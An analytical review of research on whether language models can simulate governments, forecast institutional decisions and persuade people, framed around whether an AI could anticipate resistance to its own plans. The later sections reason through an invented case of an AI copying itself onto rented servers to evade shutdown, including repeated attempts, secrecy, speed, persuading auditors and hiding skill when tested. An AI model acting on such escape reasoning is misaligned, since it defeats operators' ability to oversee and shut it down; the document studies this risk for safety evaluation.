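Solopova and colleagues report that the models' explanations stressed stability and cooperation and contained little adversarial reasoning. They had GPT-4o label the explanations, and the most common label, given to roughly a third of them, was strategic stability and de-escalation. But that label's definition also included deterrence, the balance of power and signalling to adversaries. An explanation with careful reasoning about the opponent could therefore have received the same label as one that only expressed a wish to avoid conflict.

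Repeating the 2024 experiment with current models would be fairly easy because Lamparth and colleagues published their code and prompts. A newer model might write better discussions and distinguish pacifists from sociopaths. To test whether a model can predict human choices, researchers would have to give it the backgrounds of each real team and ask what that team chose. Lamparth and colleagues withheld data that could identify the players, so an outside group might need their help or a new set of experts.

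## How well can a language model play a particular government?

A government can surprise even someone who knows exactly what each of its members wants. Suppose that three ministers have to choose between negotiating with a rival, imposing sanctions and ordering a blockade, and that they rank the options as follows:

| Minister | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign | Negotiate | Sanctions | Blockade |
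| Defence | Blockade | Negotiate | Sanctions |
| Interior | Sanctions | Blockade | Negotiate |

The ministers vote on two options at a time, and the winner then faces the remaining one. If they begin with negotiation and sanctions, negotiation wins by two votes to one but then loses to the blockade. If they begin with sanctions and the blockade, they end up negotiating, and if they begin with the blockade and negotiation, they end up with sanctions. Any of the three ministers could get their first choice by setting the order of the votes, so a forecaster has to know the voting procedure as well as the ministers.

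A leader who can overrule the ministers may still let their decision stand. In an alliance, each government has to settle its own position and then reach agreement with the others.

Institutions can also be easier to predict than individuals. Rules limit what they can do, many announce their plans, and one erratic member seldom changes the result of a vote. A central bank that meets eight times a year and explains every decision should be much easier to predict than a dictator in a crisis.

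### ChatGPT as Russia

In November 2025, the National Security Institute at George Mason University's law school had ChatGPT play Russia against fifteen defence attachés and senior military representatives from twelve NATO countries. The game tested whether an off-the-shelf model could serve as a credible red team, the side that plays the adversary. *Playing the Adversary* (Wolfe, 2026) calls the model "ChatGPT 4.0", but OpenAI has no model by that name. It was presumably GPT-4 or GPT-4o, both older than GPT-5, which was released three months before the game.

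The crisis begins when Russia anchors a drilling platform near Svalbard, inside Norway's exclusive economic zone, with an escort from its Northern Fleet. NATO has to decide whether the platform is a commercial venture or a military encroachment. Both sides had incomplete information and made their opening moves at the same time. Over the game's five turns, the attachés and ChatGPT responded to each other while a gamemaster added new developments.

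The attachés began each turn by submitting their own countries' priorities, then had 30 minutes to agree on a joint response by majority. If they failed, the alliance did nothing that turn, although individual countries could still act. The majority rule made joint action easier than in the real NATO, where every member must agree.

ChatGPT decided Russia's moves without needing anyone's agreement. Its prompt gave numerical weights to Russian institutions, the largest to Putin's regime and smaller ones to bodies such as the defence ministry, the foreign ministry and two intelligence services. The defence ministry's weight rose by 0.1 if NATO used force, and the foreign ministry's rose if diplomatic protests grew. The prompt also penalised escalation, using an average of the risks of NATO retaliation, Chinese disapproval and unrest at home. Each turn, the model summarised each institution's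 view in one line and then produced a single Russian decision. As in the simulated expert teams of Lamparth and colleagues, one model wrote everyone's part.

When Norway tried to board and inspect the platform, ChatGPT took five measures at once. It sent armed coast guard vessels to block the approach, protested to the UN Security Council, banned exports of Arctic crude oil, staged footage that made the boarding look like aggression, and began underwater operations that Russia could deny. At other times it invented a legal basis for Russia's presence and used underwater drones to map weak points in seabed cables.

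### The experts' verdict

The attachés and four Russia specialists who had not taken part assessed ChatGPT's play after the game. They found its behaviour coherent from turn to turn and recognised its mix of legal claims, economic pressure, propaganda and deniable action from real Russian conduct. ChatGPT also kept each move below the level that would provoke a united response. Some players said its fast replies kept them under pressure, but this speed is unrelated to understanding Russia.

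ChatGPT's moves divided the allies. After the response to the boarding, some attachés wanted to stay assertive, while others urged restraint because they feared losing the battle for public opinion. The invented legal claim started a debate about how to rebut a baseless but plausible-sounding argument. Wolfe concludes that ChatGPT did well at creating the kind of dilemmas a human red team would.

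But there was no human red team to compare ChatGPT with. The split may also be due more to the allies than to ChatGPT, because officers representing twelve countries might well disagree over a much cruder provocation.

The specialists mainly criticized ChatGPT's Russia for being too rational. ChatGPT never made a nuclear threat, never retaliated out of proportion and never used direct contact between heads of state to apply pressure. It showed none of the suspicion that leads Russian leaders to see hostility even in well-meant Western actions. One expert noted that people don't always associate the words "logical and measured" with the Kremlin, and another described Russian escalation as a repeated game of chicken, which was largely absent from ChatGPT's play. Its Russia also ran too smoothly, without the corruption, supply problems and distorted reports to superiors that hamper real Russian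 operations.

Participants also complained that the pressure seemed to continue whatever NATO did, which appears to contradict the finding that ChatGPT adapted its measures to NATO's actions. Both could be true if ChatGPT adapted the type of pressure to NATO's actions but not the amount. It responded to the attempted boarding with measures tailored to it, but Russia's overall pressure kept rising in small, regular steps. A real government might pull back sharply after a show of strength or lash out after a humiliation. If NATO could not have changed the level of pressure, the game was a poor way to learn which responses work.

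### Faults of the model and faults of the prompt

Wolfe traces much of this behaviour to the instructions. The penalty encouraged caution, and a nuclear threat would presumably have scored badly on at least two of the three risks it covered. The prompt gave Putin's regime the most weight but did not describe how Putin makes decisions, and it asked for "a coordinated apparatus", which ChatGPT delivered. Raising one ministry's weight by 0.1 was not enough to change the pattern of play. The prompt also left out the GRU, Russia's military intelligence service, which plays a large part in sabotage and disinformation.

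In Payne's tournament, escalation gained territory, and nearly every game involved nuclear strikes or threats of them. In a separate game, ChatGPT was penalized for escalating and made no nuclear threats. The models and scenarios also differed, but it would be rash to conclude from either result that a language model will consistently portray a nuclear power that way.

Other errors were more clearly the model's own. ChatGPT cited the 1974 convention on safety at sea as the basis for a "Scientific Safety Zone" around the platform, but the Latvian attaché pointed out that the convention doesn't provide for such zones. ChatGPT also offered Poland better terms on liquefied natural gas, which Russia doesn't sell to Poland. These errors got through even though the gamemaster was checking the output for obvious mistakes.

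ChatGPT's failure to use knowledge about Russia is harder to classify. It had surely read about the GRU, Putin's nuclear rhetoric and corruption in the Russian army. The designers expected it to draw on what it knew about real-world constraints, and it mostly didn't. A human specialist with the same briefing might have brought up the GRU unprompted. But a specialist who had to follow the same scoring rule might also have avoided nuclear threats, so the game doesn't show whether ChatGPT lacked the knowledge or was following the rule. Running the game again without the penalty would help settle this.

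Wolfe recommends giving future models a profile of the leader that covers personal triggers, tolerance for risk and sensitivity to humiliation. This would probably make the play more convincing, but the insight would come from whoever wrote the profile. To test the model's own understanding, the designers could ask it to write the profile and have specialists mark it.

The specialists also wanted ChatGPT to explain its decisions better. The prompt had asked for a rationale of two or three sentences but not for the alternatives the model had rejected, so most rationales only described what a move would achieve. A fuller record would help evaluators after the game, but showing it to the players would make the game less realistic, because Russia doesn't tell NATO why it rejected other options.

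### Plausible behaviour and accurate prediction

Experts had to judge ChatGPT's decisions because the crisis was fictional and there was no real Russian decision to compare them with. Wolfe acknowledges that validating such behaviour is inherently difficult. Experts can recognise a move that resembles past Russian behaviour, but a real government sometimes acts in ways they consider out of character. In early 2022, many specialists doubted that Russia would launch a full-scale invasion of Ukraine, and they might have criticised a red team that ordered one.

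The criticism that ChatGPT was too rational could be wrong for the same reason. ChatGPT went five turns without making a nuclear threat, and Russia might handle a real dispute over a drilling platform the same way. Nobody knows whether it would, and the experts differed widely on some points.

A stronger test would have several human red teams play Russia in the same scenario, and specialists would judge all the transcripts without knowing which came from a model. This would show whether ChatGPT was less convincing than the people it might replace, but not what Russia would do. To measure how well the model predicts Russia's actions, researchers would need to test it on real events that happened after its training ended.

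### Changing only the country's name

The Arctic prompt contained so much detail that it's hard to tell what effect the word "Russia" had by itself. Researchers at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a think tank in Washington, and the company Scale AI ran a much simpler test in which they could change only the country. *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2025) describes 400 expert-written scenarios about an "Actor A" and an "Actor B". The researchers filled in different countries to produce 66,473 questions and put them to seven models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

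In one scenario, Actor A has declared a border treaty void, but Actor B considers the matter settled. The model has to say whether Actor A should accept Actor B's position or send troops to occupy the disputed area. The pairs of countries used as the two actors include India and Pakistan, but also Germany and France.

When the only choice was whether to use force, three models (Gemini 1.5 Pro, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2 72B) recommended force more than half of the time for both the United States and the United Kingdom. No model did so for China, India or Russia. The models also tended to recommend less intervention abroad to China and Russia. More than 75 per cent of the time, they advised each of the five countries to cooperate, but they advised against cooperation somewhat more often for China, Russia and India. The results were much the same when the researchers used only scenarios that applied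 to all five countries.

A later version of the benchmark (2026) added DeepSeek V3, which was among the more escalatory models. CSIS's short summary, *Asking AI How to Respond to a Foreign Policy Decision*, reports that all eight models gave more escalatory advice to the United States, the United Kingdom and France than to China and Russia.

The models clearly associate different behaviour with different countries, but they don't follow the stereotype of an aggressive Russia and a peaceful Britain. A model using that stereotype to predict what each country would do would presumably have chosen force more often for Russia. However, the questions were about what a country *should* do. A model might advise Russia against force because it disapproves of Russian aggression, and advise the United States to use force because its training texts contain many arguments by Americans for doing so. Its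 advice to the United States might also reflect how often the country uses force abroad. The benchmark can't distinguish these explanations, and Jensen and colleagues say that it has no ground truth.

Elbaum and Panter summarise the result as models acting most aggressively when "assigned to play" the United States or the United Kingdom, but the models were giving advice, and an adviser can recommend a policy while being sure that the government will reject it. In the same team's later benchmark on nuclear decisions, most models chose nuclear options most often for North Korea, so models aren't consistently bolder on behalf of Western countries.

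The benchmark also treats each state as a single decision-maker. In one scenario, a trade deal would make cars cheaper, but unions fearing job losses are pressing the government to reject it. The model can only recommend joining or rejecting the deal. In reality, the outcome might depend on which party needs the unions' votes, who controls the trade committee and whether the head of government cares. Jensen and colleagues acknowledge that calling a state an actor lumps together bureaucracies, domestic pressures and individuals. This simplification is reasonable for comparing models' preferences but would be a serious weakness in a forecast.

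### Historical wars and legislatures

Researchers can check a simulation of a real decision against what happened, provided that the outcome wasn't in the model's training data. Historical wars are therefore a poor test. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) describes WarAgent, a 2024 system in which language models play states in past conflicts such as the two World Wars. According to *Retrieval-Augmented Simulacra* (2025), models that received suitable background information formed diplomatic relations close to the historical ones. But every large language model's training data includes accounts of the alliances of 1914. Changing the countries' names might not help, because a model could still identify the situation from the balance of armies and treaties.

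Recent votes in a legislature are a better test. Kreutner, Lutz and Strohmaier (2025), in *Persona-driven Simulation of Voting Behavior in the European Parliament*, had models predict 27,770 individual votes by 710 members on 47 major proposals in 2024. The most successful prompt gave each member's name, age, gender, birthplace, country, national party and European group. It also included the speeches that the groups' representatives had made before the vote, with names and parties removed. The best model, a version of Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters, finished training before the first vote, so its training data could not have included the results.

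About 77 per cent of the votes were in favour, so always predicting "for" would be right equally often. Kreutner and colleagues therefore used a weighted F1 score, which has a maximum of 1 and gives less credit to a forecaster who never identifies the rarer votes. The best model scored 0.793, compared with 0.666 for always predicting "for", and correctly predicted the majority position of a European group 86 per cent of the time.

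This is a real improvement over the baseline, but it doesn't require much insight into individuals. National party was the most useful information about a member, and anyone who follows European politics knows roughly where the parties stand. The speeches also helped, but they mattered less than one might expect, and a forecaster working a month before the vote wouldn't have them. When the researchers replaced the speeches with ones arguing the opposite, a version of the prompt without step-by-step reasoning still scored 0.753, down from 0.772.

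The model's mistakes are more worrying for anyone who wants to predict opposition. It almost never predicted an abstention, predicted too many votes in favour and did worst on the groups at the far left and far right. When it was not given a member's identity to adopt, it voted for 43 of the 47 proposals. It was therefore most accurate for politicians who vote roughly as it does and least accurate for those who often object. The speeches may partly explain this, since about two thirds of them supported the proposal.

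Researchers have also simulated votes in the US Congress and negotiations between coalition parties, as *Can Commercial LLMs Be Parliamentary Political Companions?* (2026) notes.

### The Federal Reserve

The Federal Open Market Committee, whose twelve voting members set the main US interest rate, is a common subject for these simulations. It makes the same kind of decision eight times a year, and its members give many speeches about their views.

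In *FOMC In Silico*, Kazinnik and Sinclair (2026) had copies of GPT-4o play the members of the Federal Open Market Committee. Each copy received economic data from before the meeting and a description of its member's career and views. The simulated members discussed the economy, stated the rates they favoured and voted on a proposal from the chair. In *FedSight AI*, Hou, Rao and colleagues (2025) used three typical members instead of real individuals. In *A Persona-based Rate Action Index*, Helm and Dassori (2026) gave a smaller model access to each real member's past statements and asked it questions about monetary policy. They used the answers to estimate how inclined the committee was to raise or cut rates.

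The table below shows how often each method correctly predicted whether the committee would raise, cut or hold the rate. The last column, which comes from the committee's public record, shows how often it would have been correct to predict the same decision as last time.

| Study | Scheduled or simulated meetings | Accuracy | Always "hold" | Same as last time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kazinnik and Sinclair | 218 (2000–2026) | 91% | 66% | – |
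| Hou and colleagues | 16 (2023–2024) | 100% | 56% | 75% |
| Helm and Dassori | 32 (2022–2025) | 69% | 47% | 78% |

Changes in interest rates tend to come in runs, so repeating the last decision is a much harder baseline to beat than always predicting a hold. Helm and Dassori's method beats the easier baseline but loses to the harder one. It could still help predict changes of direction, because they report that their index moves about nine months ahead of the rate. Their simulated members were convincing imitations, though this evidently didn't guarantee a good forecast of the committee. Given a simulated answer, a classifier picked the right member out of 17 in 48 per cent of cases, compared with 6 per cent by chance, and it did poorly at telling simulated statements from real ones.

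Hou and colleagues' perfect score is less impressive than it looks. Their agents received probabilities calculated from the futures market, where traders bet on the committee's next decision, and the researchers did not report how accurate those probabilities were on their own. The two other methods they compared on the same meetings were right 31 per cent and 62.5 per cent of the time, both worse than the naive rule. The agents also ran on GPT-4o, whose training data extended to October 2023, so the model may already have seen the outcomes of six of the 16 meetings. Hou and colleagues argue that their system reasons about the decisions instead of remembering them, but they did not test this.

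Kazinnik and Sinclair tested whether the simulation relied on the model's memory of past decisions. The model could often recall those decisions when asked directly, so the concern is justified. But the simulation's average error was 8.2 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point) before October 2023 and 9.1 afterwards, a difference small enough to be due to chance, though the later period contains only about 22 meetings. The largest errors also occurred at emergency meetings whose outcomes the model could recall, which is further evidence that it wasn't simply using its memory.

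Their simulation also beat the rule of predicting no change, especially at the 74 meetings where the committee changed the rate. At those meetings, the simulation missed by 12.8 basis points on average and the rule by 37. The rule was exactly right at the other 144, so its average error over all the meetings was about 12.6 points, compared with 8.3 for the simulation.

Sinclair also ran a test a few hours before the July 2025 meeting, according to the Columbian College of Arts and Sciences' *Faux Fed, Real Stakes*. An earlier version of *FOMC In Silico* (2025) gives the simulated members' average as 4.42 per cent, within the 4.25 to 4.50 per cent range that the real committee kept. The model can't have known the result, but a forecast of no change would also have been right.

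*Modeling Hawkish-Dovish Latent Beliefs in Multi-Agent Debate-Based LLMs* (2025) criticises many earlier forecasts for treating the committee as one decision-maker. The objection is fair in principle, but Kazinnik and Sinclair found that simulating the debate produced no better forecasts than mechanically combining the members' individual views. The discussion mainly helped the simulated members agree, since removing it increased dissent by about 40 per cent. The choice of members mattered far more. In a scenario with high inflation and a weak economy, replacing four of the twelve members with people known for favouring high interest rates changed the year-end rate by 168 basis points.

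Kazinnik and Sinclair also tested what would happen if the president demanded a particular rate. When only the chair received the demand, the other members outvoted the chair and the decision stayed the same. When the president made the demand publicly, the members' preferred rates moved by about a tenth of the change the president wanted.

This is the closest any of these simulations comes to an institution resisting an attempt to control it, but the evidence here is also the weakest. Judged against the committee's record, the simulation predicts routine meetings well, but that record doesn't show how real members would respond to a chair acting on a president's orders. The simulation was also least accurate when events forced the committee out of its routine.

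## What do game results tell us about resistance in the real world?

In the Federal Reserve simulation, only the eleven other committee members could outvote the chair, and their views were known. Real opponents and their views are rarely all known in advance. They may include people who had no part in the dispute when it began, and they may do things nobody had thought of.

### What an actor would have to foresee

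Take an invented case. An AI system that runs a freight company's computers copies itself onto rented servers so that its operators can't switch it off. To judge whether this will work, it has to foresee five things:

| What the system must foresee | Example | Closest studies |
|---|---|---|
| Who will object | An accountant questions the bill for the servers | Forecasts of votes in parliaments and central banks |
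| What they can do | The server company suspends the account | Wargames |
| When they will combine | Both companies and the police share what they know | Diplomacy |
| How they will react once deceived | An engineer who believed the copies were backups stops trusting the system's reports | Diplomacy, nuclear tournament |
| Which new measures they will invent | Server companies set up a joint blacklist | None |

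In the studies of votes, researchers tell the model who the voters are and what they are voting on. The model only has to predict how each person will vote, so it never has to think of someone it hasn't been told about, such as the accountant.

A game's rules usually state what each player can do. The Arctic wargame left more of this open, and ChatGPT based a safety zone on a convention that doesn't provide for one.

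Diplomacy is the best test of when opponents will combine. A player's six opponents can form 57 different groups of two or more. Twenty organisations could form more than a million, though most would make no sense in practice. Many of the other games have only one opponent, so no group can form. Models in the nuclear tournament did mention onlookers. In a game against its own copy, Claude justified a huge escalation by writing that otherwise "every rival worldwide will see that sustained pressure can defeat my resolve". But the game contained no other states, so it could not test that prediction. Payne lists crises with several parties as future work.

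The evidence on deception is limited. A betrayed ally in Diplomacy can retaliate, but CICERO didn't plan for how a broken promise would affect later turns. In the nuclear tournament, opponents had a record of how often Claude went further than it had announced, but Payne writes that they failed to adapt. Those opponents were models, and people might notice the pattern sooner or hold a grudge longer.

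No published game study seems to have asked a model to predict a measure that didn't exist yet. The attachés in the Arctic wargame could apparently propose any response they liked, so they might have invented a new one, but Wolfe reports no forecasts by ChatGPT to compare with what they did. In the studies where models described their moves in their own words, the models were choosing actions rather than predicting someone else's.

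### Why a good result may not carry over

Fixed options and known rules make a rival in a game easier to predict than a real one. When a model picks its rival's next move from a list of 30, the right move is already on the list, whereas a model predicting a real government has to think of it. Diplomacy players also can't change the number of supply centres needed to win, but a parliament that is losing a dispute can pass a new law. Singer makes a related point about training military systems on past conflicts: no two wars are the same, and data from the counterinsurgencies in Iraq and Afghanistan are a poor guide to today's wars.

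The stakes are also low, since participants risk only some embarrassment in a wargame or a small bonus in a bargaining study. People who could lose their jobs or their freedom might fight much harder than anyone does in a game, or they might give in sooner. It isn't clear whether a model trained on games would overestimate or underestimate real resistance.

Many of the opponents in these games are other models, which may reason much like the model being tested. Panda and Reddie argue that this alone rules out conclusions about human conflict. Their objection doesn't apply to CICERO's league or to the negotiations with business students, where the opponents were people.

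A model may also seem to predict events that it is actually remembering, as can happen in simulations of historical wars. *When AI Navigates the Fog of War* (2026) avoids this by testing models on a conflict that began after their training had ended. According to *AI forecasting in 2026*, papers claiming that models beat the best human forecasters have instead relied on questions whose answers were already known, and many of them report that information leaked into their tests.

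A model may also behave differently if it recognises a test. Chupilkin's models became much less willing to start a war when he told them they were being tested, but his result doesn't show how often models recognise a test without being told. A model that did recognise one could hold back its aggression or its skill, and a researcher who saw only the game would have trouble telling which.

Finally, scoring can change how a player behaves even when its understanding of the opponent stays the same. Models escalated readily in the nuclear tournament, which rewarded escalation, while ChatGPT played a cautious Russia in the Arctic game, which penalised it. In a simplified, invented example, a player correctly expects its rival to choose a move with an escalation value of 100, and is deciding between a move of 100 and one of 450. If it gains a point for every 100 by which it exceeds its rival,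 the move of 450 scores better. If it also loses a point for every 50 of its own escalation, the move of 100 scores better.

| Player's move | Reward only | Reward and penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | −2 |
| 450 | +3.5 | −5.5 |

The player should choose 450 under the first rule and 100 under the second. An observer might call it hawkish in one game and dovish in the other, although it made the same forecast in both.

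The outcome of a game depends on the models playing it as well as the rules. In one scenario of the nuclear tournament, a game between Claude and Gemini escalated to a threat of all-out nuclear attack and ended after 16 turns. In the same scenario, two copies of GPT-5.2 never went beyond a nuclear alert. But comparing models under one set of rules only shows how they differ from each other, and gives little evidence of how any of them would act under the incentives of a real conflict.

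### Why a bad result is no comfort

Many of the failures come from weak or old models, including those in the expert comparison by Lamparth and colleagues and in most of Xie and colleagues' training experiments. Researchers also tend to test models with a short prompt and no preparation, while someone who badly wanted a good forecast would do more to prepare them.

One way to improve a language model's forecasts is further training. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) uses reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers, to train language models to forecast world events. It argues that such models could have lasting advantages over people because they can take in far more material and revise their predictions as soon as news arrives. Another way is to build better tools around an existing model. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some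 of the best human forecasters* describes start-ups that combine models from several companies and have them debate. The start-ups also give their systems old data, ask about events that have since happened, and adjust the instructions until the forecasts improve. They can repeat this as often as they like because the system retains nothing from the previous attempt.

An actor may also need only one plan that works. If each of ten plans has an independent 10 per cent chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65 per cent. This assumes that failed attempts have no consequences. If people shut an AI system down after its first failure, its chance remains 10 per cent. How much a poor forecaster gains from repeated attempts therefore depends on whether anyone notices its failures.

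The opposite calculation applies when one plan has several steps. If the plan requires correct answers to all five questions about resistance, and the system has an independent 80 per cent chance of getting each one right, it will get all five right only 33 per cent of the time. A plan that depends on fewer of these answers is safer.

An adversary that acts fast enough may not need to understand its opponents. The attachés in the Arctic game had 30 minutes to agree on a joint response. An adversary that could have forced a decision every ten minutes might have prevented joint action without knowing what the attachés thought. Short deadlines also make people's decisions worse. Singer notes that leaders tend to fix on the first ideas they hear, and that some of the most dangerous American options in the Cuban Missile Crisis came up in the first days and were later discarded. He is concerned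 about fast weapons that leave people less time to think, but the same weakness would help anyone who acted before an institution could meet.

Secrecy can remove even more of them, because people can't oppose something they don't know about. But the first question remains, because the freight company's system still has to anticipate the accountant.

### Can models predict real events as well as people?

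Metaculus, a forecasting platform, runs contests in which professional forecasters and AI systems (bots) give probabilities for future events. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives the bot team's score against the professionals in each contest. A score of zero means the two sides did equally well.

| Contest | Bot team's score |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
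| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.3 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.3 |

The latest gap could easily be due to chance (p = 0.935). That p-value implies a margin of error of about 6 points either way, so the professionals may still be somewhat better or somewhat worse than the bots. A gap as large as the one in 2025 is now very unlikely, so the bots' defeat that year was no longer a good guide to their ability within a year.

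The summer figure is for a team of the ten best bots. A team of all 274 bots scored −12.1, so a test of a typical system can badly underestimate the best ones. The best people were still ahead individually, taking the top four places and six of the top ten, down from nine in the spring.

Other contests also suggest that AI systems are catching up with the best human forecasters. In October 2025, Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* reported that the best model it had tested still trailed the superforecasters, people with an exceptional record in forecasting tournaments. The model's Brier score was 0.101 and the superforecasters' was 0.081, where lower is better. By July 2026, the institute thought that the best AI systems had probably caught up on ForecastBench, its continually updated set of questions. On 5 September, according to the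 Hindustan Times, an AI system won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, and others came second and fifth. A year earlier, the forecaster Robert de Neufville had written that language models couldn't compete with the best people on social and political questions. His *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) says they are now close, though he has since started working with a company that builds AI forecasters.

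The claim about ForecastBench has drawn objections, mainly from Good Judgment, a company that supplies superforecasters' predictions to clients and so has an interest in the answer. Good Judgment objects in *Not So Fast* that the human scores come from a single exercise in 2024, so the AI systems are catching up with a fixed record instead of current human forecasts. It adds in *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* that the benchmark has only yes/no questions, and it suspects that some entrants copy the current price on a prediction market, where people bet on events.

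That market price is a good baseline because anyone can copy it. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a pseudonymous forum post, reports that 442 of the entrants did worse than the market price they had received, and that none clearly beat it once the analysis allowed for the number of entrants. The superforecasters didn't clearly beat it either, so this is no evidence that they are better than the models. But a good score can reflect the judgement of the people who set the price, and a system planning something in secret would have no market to copy.

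Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* says that the results fit equality between AI models and superforecasters better than an AI lead, and announces a new round with superforecasters in autumn 2026. The Metaculus results, which come from live contests with people, support the same conclusion without relying on the 2024 scores.

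Anticipating resistance requires more than matching the best human forecasters. Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, explains that ForecastBench combines questions from prediction markets with others generated automatically from databases of armed conflicts, economic statistics and share prices. A model could score well on average across these questions but still predict governments' decisions poorly.

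The people who write forecasting questions also do some of the forecaster's work. One Metaculus Cup question was whether an American state or a European Union country would restrict the building of data centres. This is about institutions resisting AI, but the question's writer had already named the measure and the institutions that might take it, so the forecaster only had to estimate a probability.

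Forecasters in these contests also don't affect the events they predict. Germany, for example, doesn't change its policy on data centres in response to a bot's entry, so people can check the bot's forecast. A system deciding whether to copy itself needs to forecast what people would do if it did and if it didn't. Only one of these will happen, so nobody can check the other forecast.

Resistance often begins with a surprise, so forecasters have to revise their forecasts quickly. *When AI Navigates the Fog of War* cites a 2025 study by Yuan and colleagues, which found that models usually changed their forecasts too little, and inconsistently, when new evidence arrived. The best current systems may no longer have this problem.

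### Can persuasion replace prediction?

An actor who can change objectors' minds has less need to foresee what they would have done. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, tested how well AI systems do this compared with skilled people. In three of their four experiments, British participants rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI system, and rated it again. The researchers didn't tell them which they were talking to. Effects are in points on the scale, compared with a chat about something non-political:

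| Human persuaders | Their effect | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary participants | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

The debaters had chosen the issues, researched them for about eight hours each and stood to win up to £1,000. Many of them later received about eight hours of coaching. During it, they could practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written in their place. They improved by 1 point, which could be chance, and AI still led them by 4.1 points.

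The AI's lead seems to have come from the volume of information it supplied. Its messages averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters' messages averaged 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When the researchers made the AI write at human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. Across the groups of persuaders, the number of factual claims per conversation predicted the effect very closely, and better than the number of accurate claims did.

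The researchers told the AI to provide information no matter whom it was talking to, which requires little understanding of that person. Human persuaders who said they relied more on stories, listening or their partner's values than on facts did no better than those who relied on facts.

In the fourth experiment, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to an AI system or to a canvasser from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years. Compared with the non-political chat, the AI raised the average donation by 21 pence and the canvassers raised it by 7 pence.

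The participants were also bad at noticing falsehoods. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate barely correlated with whether people felt the persuader had lied (0.05). This would help a deceiver until someone else checked the claims. Hackenburg and colleagues didn't study how people react after they discover that a persuader has misled them, so that question remains open here too.

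Five to ten months later, the AI's influence on people's opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' influence was undetectable. The effect on donations had also disappeared after about four and a half months. This fading is a serious weakness for a political campaign, but someone trying to avoid a shutdown might need an engineer's agreement for only a few hours.

The greater obstacle is getting people to talk to the AI at all. These participants had signed up for paid surveys and spent about 14 minutes talking to a stranger. An official who suspects a system of wrongdoing can stop reading its messages. Hackenburg and colleagues also point out that login and verification systems already limit whom an AI can reach, and that an AI that is more persuasive than strangers may not be more persuasive than people the audience knows and trusts. The AI would have to persuade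 everyone who could stop the plan, since one person's refusal may be enough to stop it. In August 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported such a refusal by a software maintainer, who turned down malicious code from an AI agent.

### Does skill turn into power?

Payne sees real strategic skill in how the models played his tournament. The prompts and rules weaken some of his examples, but the forecasting contests and persuasion experiments support the broader claim that models have such skill, without relying on wargames. AI systems now match or beat highly skilled people at both forecasting and persuasion.

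*AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, argues that an AI system's capability doesn't readily become power, because people and institutions decide what the system may control. A system that forecasts very well can't do much with its forecasts if it has no access to money, accounts or machinery.

Singer thinks leaders wouldn't give up nuclear decisions to an AI system, however capable it was. He cites an American law that calls for keeping a human in the loop for these decisions, and a 2024 agreement between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping that AI should never have the authority to launch nuclear weapons. He also cites a study of more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals from the Chinese military, none of which concerned nuclear decisions. But he describes how heavily the American, Israeli and Iranian forces relied on AI to find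 targets in their 2026 war. Institutions can refuse to delegate one decision and still delegate many others, so the nuclear example supports Narayanan and Kapoor only where people strongly want to keep control.

Narayanan and Kapoor also predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events or at persuading people to act against their own interests. The first prediction has held so far, but narrowly, since bots now match teams of professionals and nobody has shown that they are clearly better. The second is harder to judge, because changing someone's opinion about a policy doesn't make them act against their interests, and a donor who gives away part of £1 may be glad to have done so. The persuasion experiments therefore don't refute the prediction, but they make it less safe to assume that skilled people will always be more persuasive than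 AI.

The disagreement is about how well institutions can control a system that can influence the people who exercise that control. A system with what Carlsmith calls strategic awareness might well know whom to persuade. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that a system with harmful goals could try to sway the people who audit it. Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that institutions don't have to depend on one auditor, and can require several approvals, keep records and limit a system's access in advance. These measures work even if nobody wins an argument with the system. Games between models can't show whether institutions will adopt them before they need them, because that depends on people.

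### What would a better test look like?

The opponents should be people who have run institutions. In a game about the freight company, some would play the company and others would play a regulator, a bank, a newspaper and the police. They could write down any move they liked, and an umpire would decide its effect. The institutions should have unfamiliar rules, set out in a handbook given to all sides, so that the model couldn't rely on what it had read about real institutions.

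Before each turn, the model would give the umpire forecasts that the players couldn't see. It would state the probability that each party will object, that any two of them will act together, and that someone will discover a particular lie and retaliate. It would also list the measures it expected that weren't in the handbook. After the game, judges who didn't know who had written each list would compare it with what the players had done, to test whether a model can foresee measures that players invent.

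Human experts would forecast the same events as the language models, using the same information. The researchers would also make forecasts using a few naive rules, such as "nobody new will object" and "the players will use only what is in the handbook". They should report separately how accurate each set of forecasts was on the turns when something changed.

Choosing moves at random can solve the problem that forecasts about actions not taken can't be scored. Each turn, the model would name two moves it was willing to make and forecast the response to each, and the umpire would toss a coin to decide which move it played. The model wouldn't know in advance which of the two forecasts would be scored. Over many turns, the scores would measure how well it understood the effects of its own actions.

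Such a test would have to be fairly large. If an event has a 70 per cent chance of happening, a perfect forecast's Brier score beats that of a constant 50 per cent by only 0.04 on average. On a single event, the difference is either +0.16 or −0.24, with a standard deviation of 0.18. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the gap at the usual 5 per cent significance level, researchers need about

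(2.8 × 0.183 / 0.04)² ≈ 165

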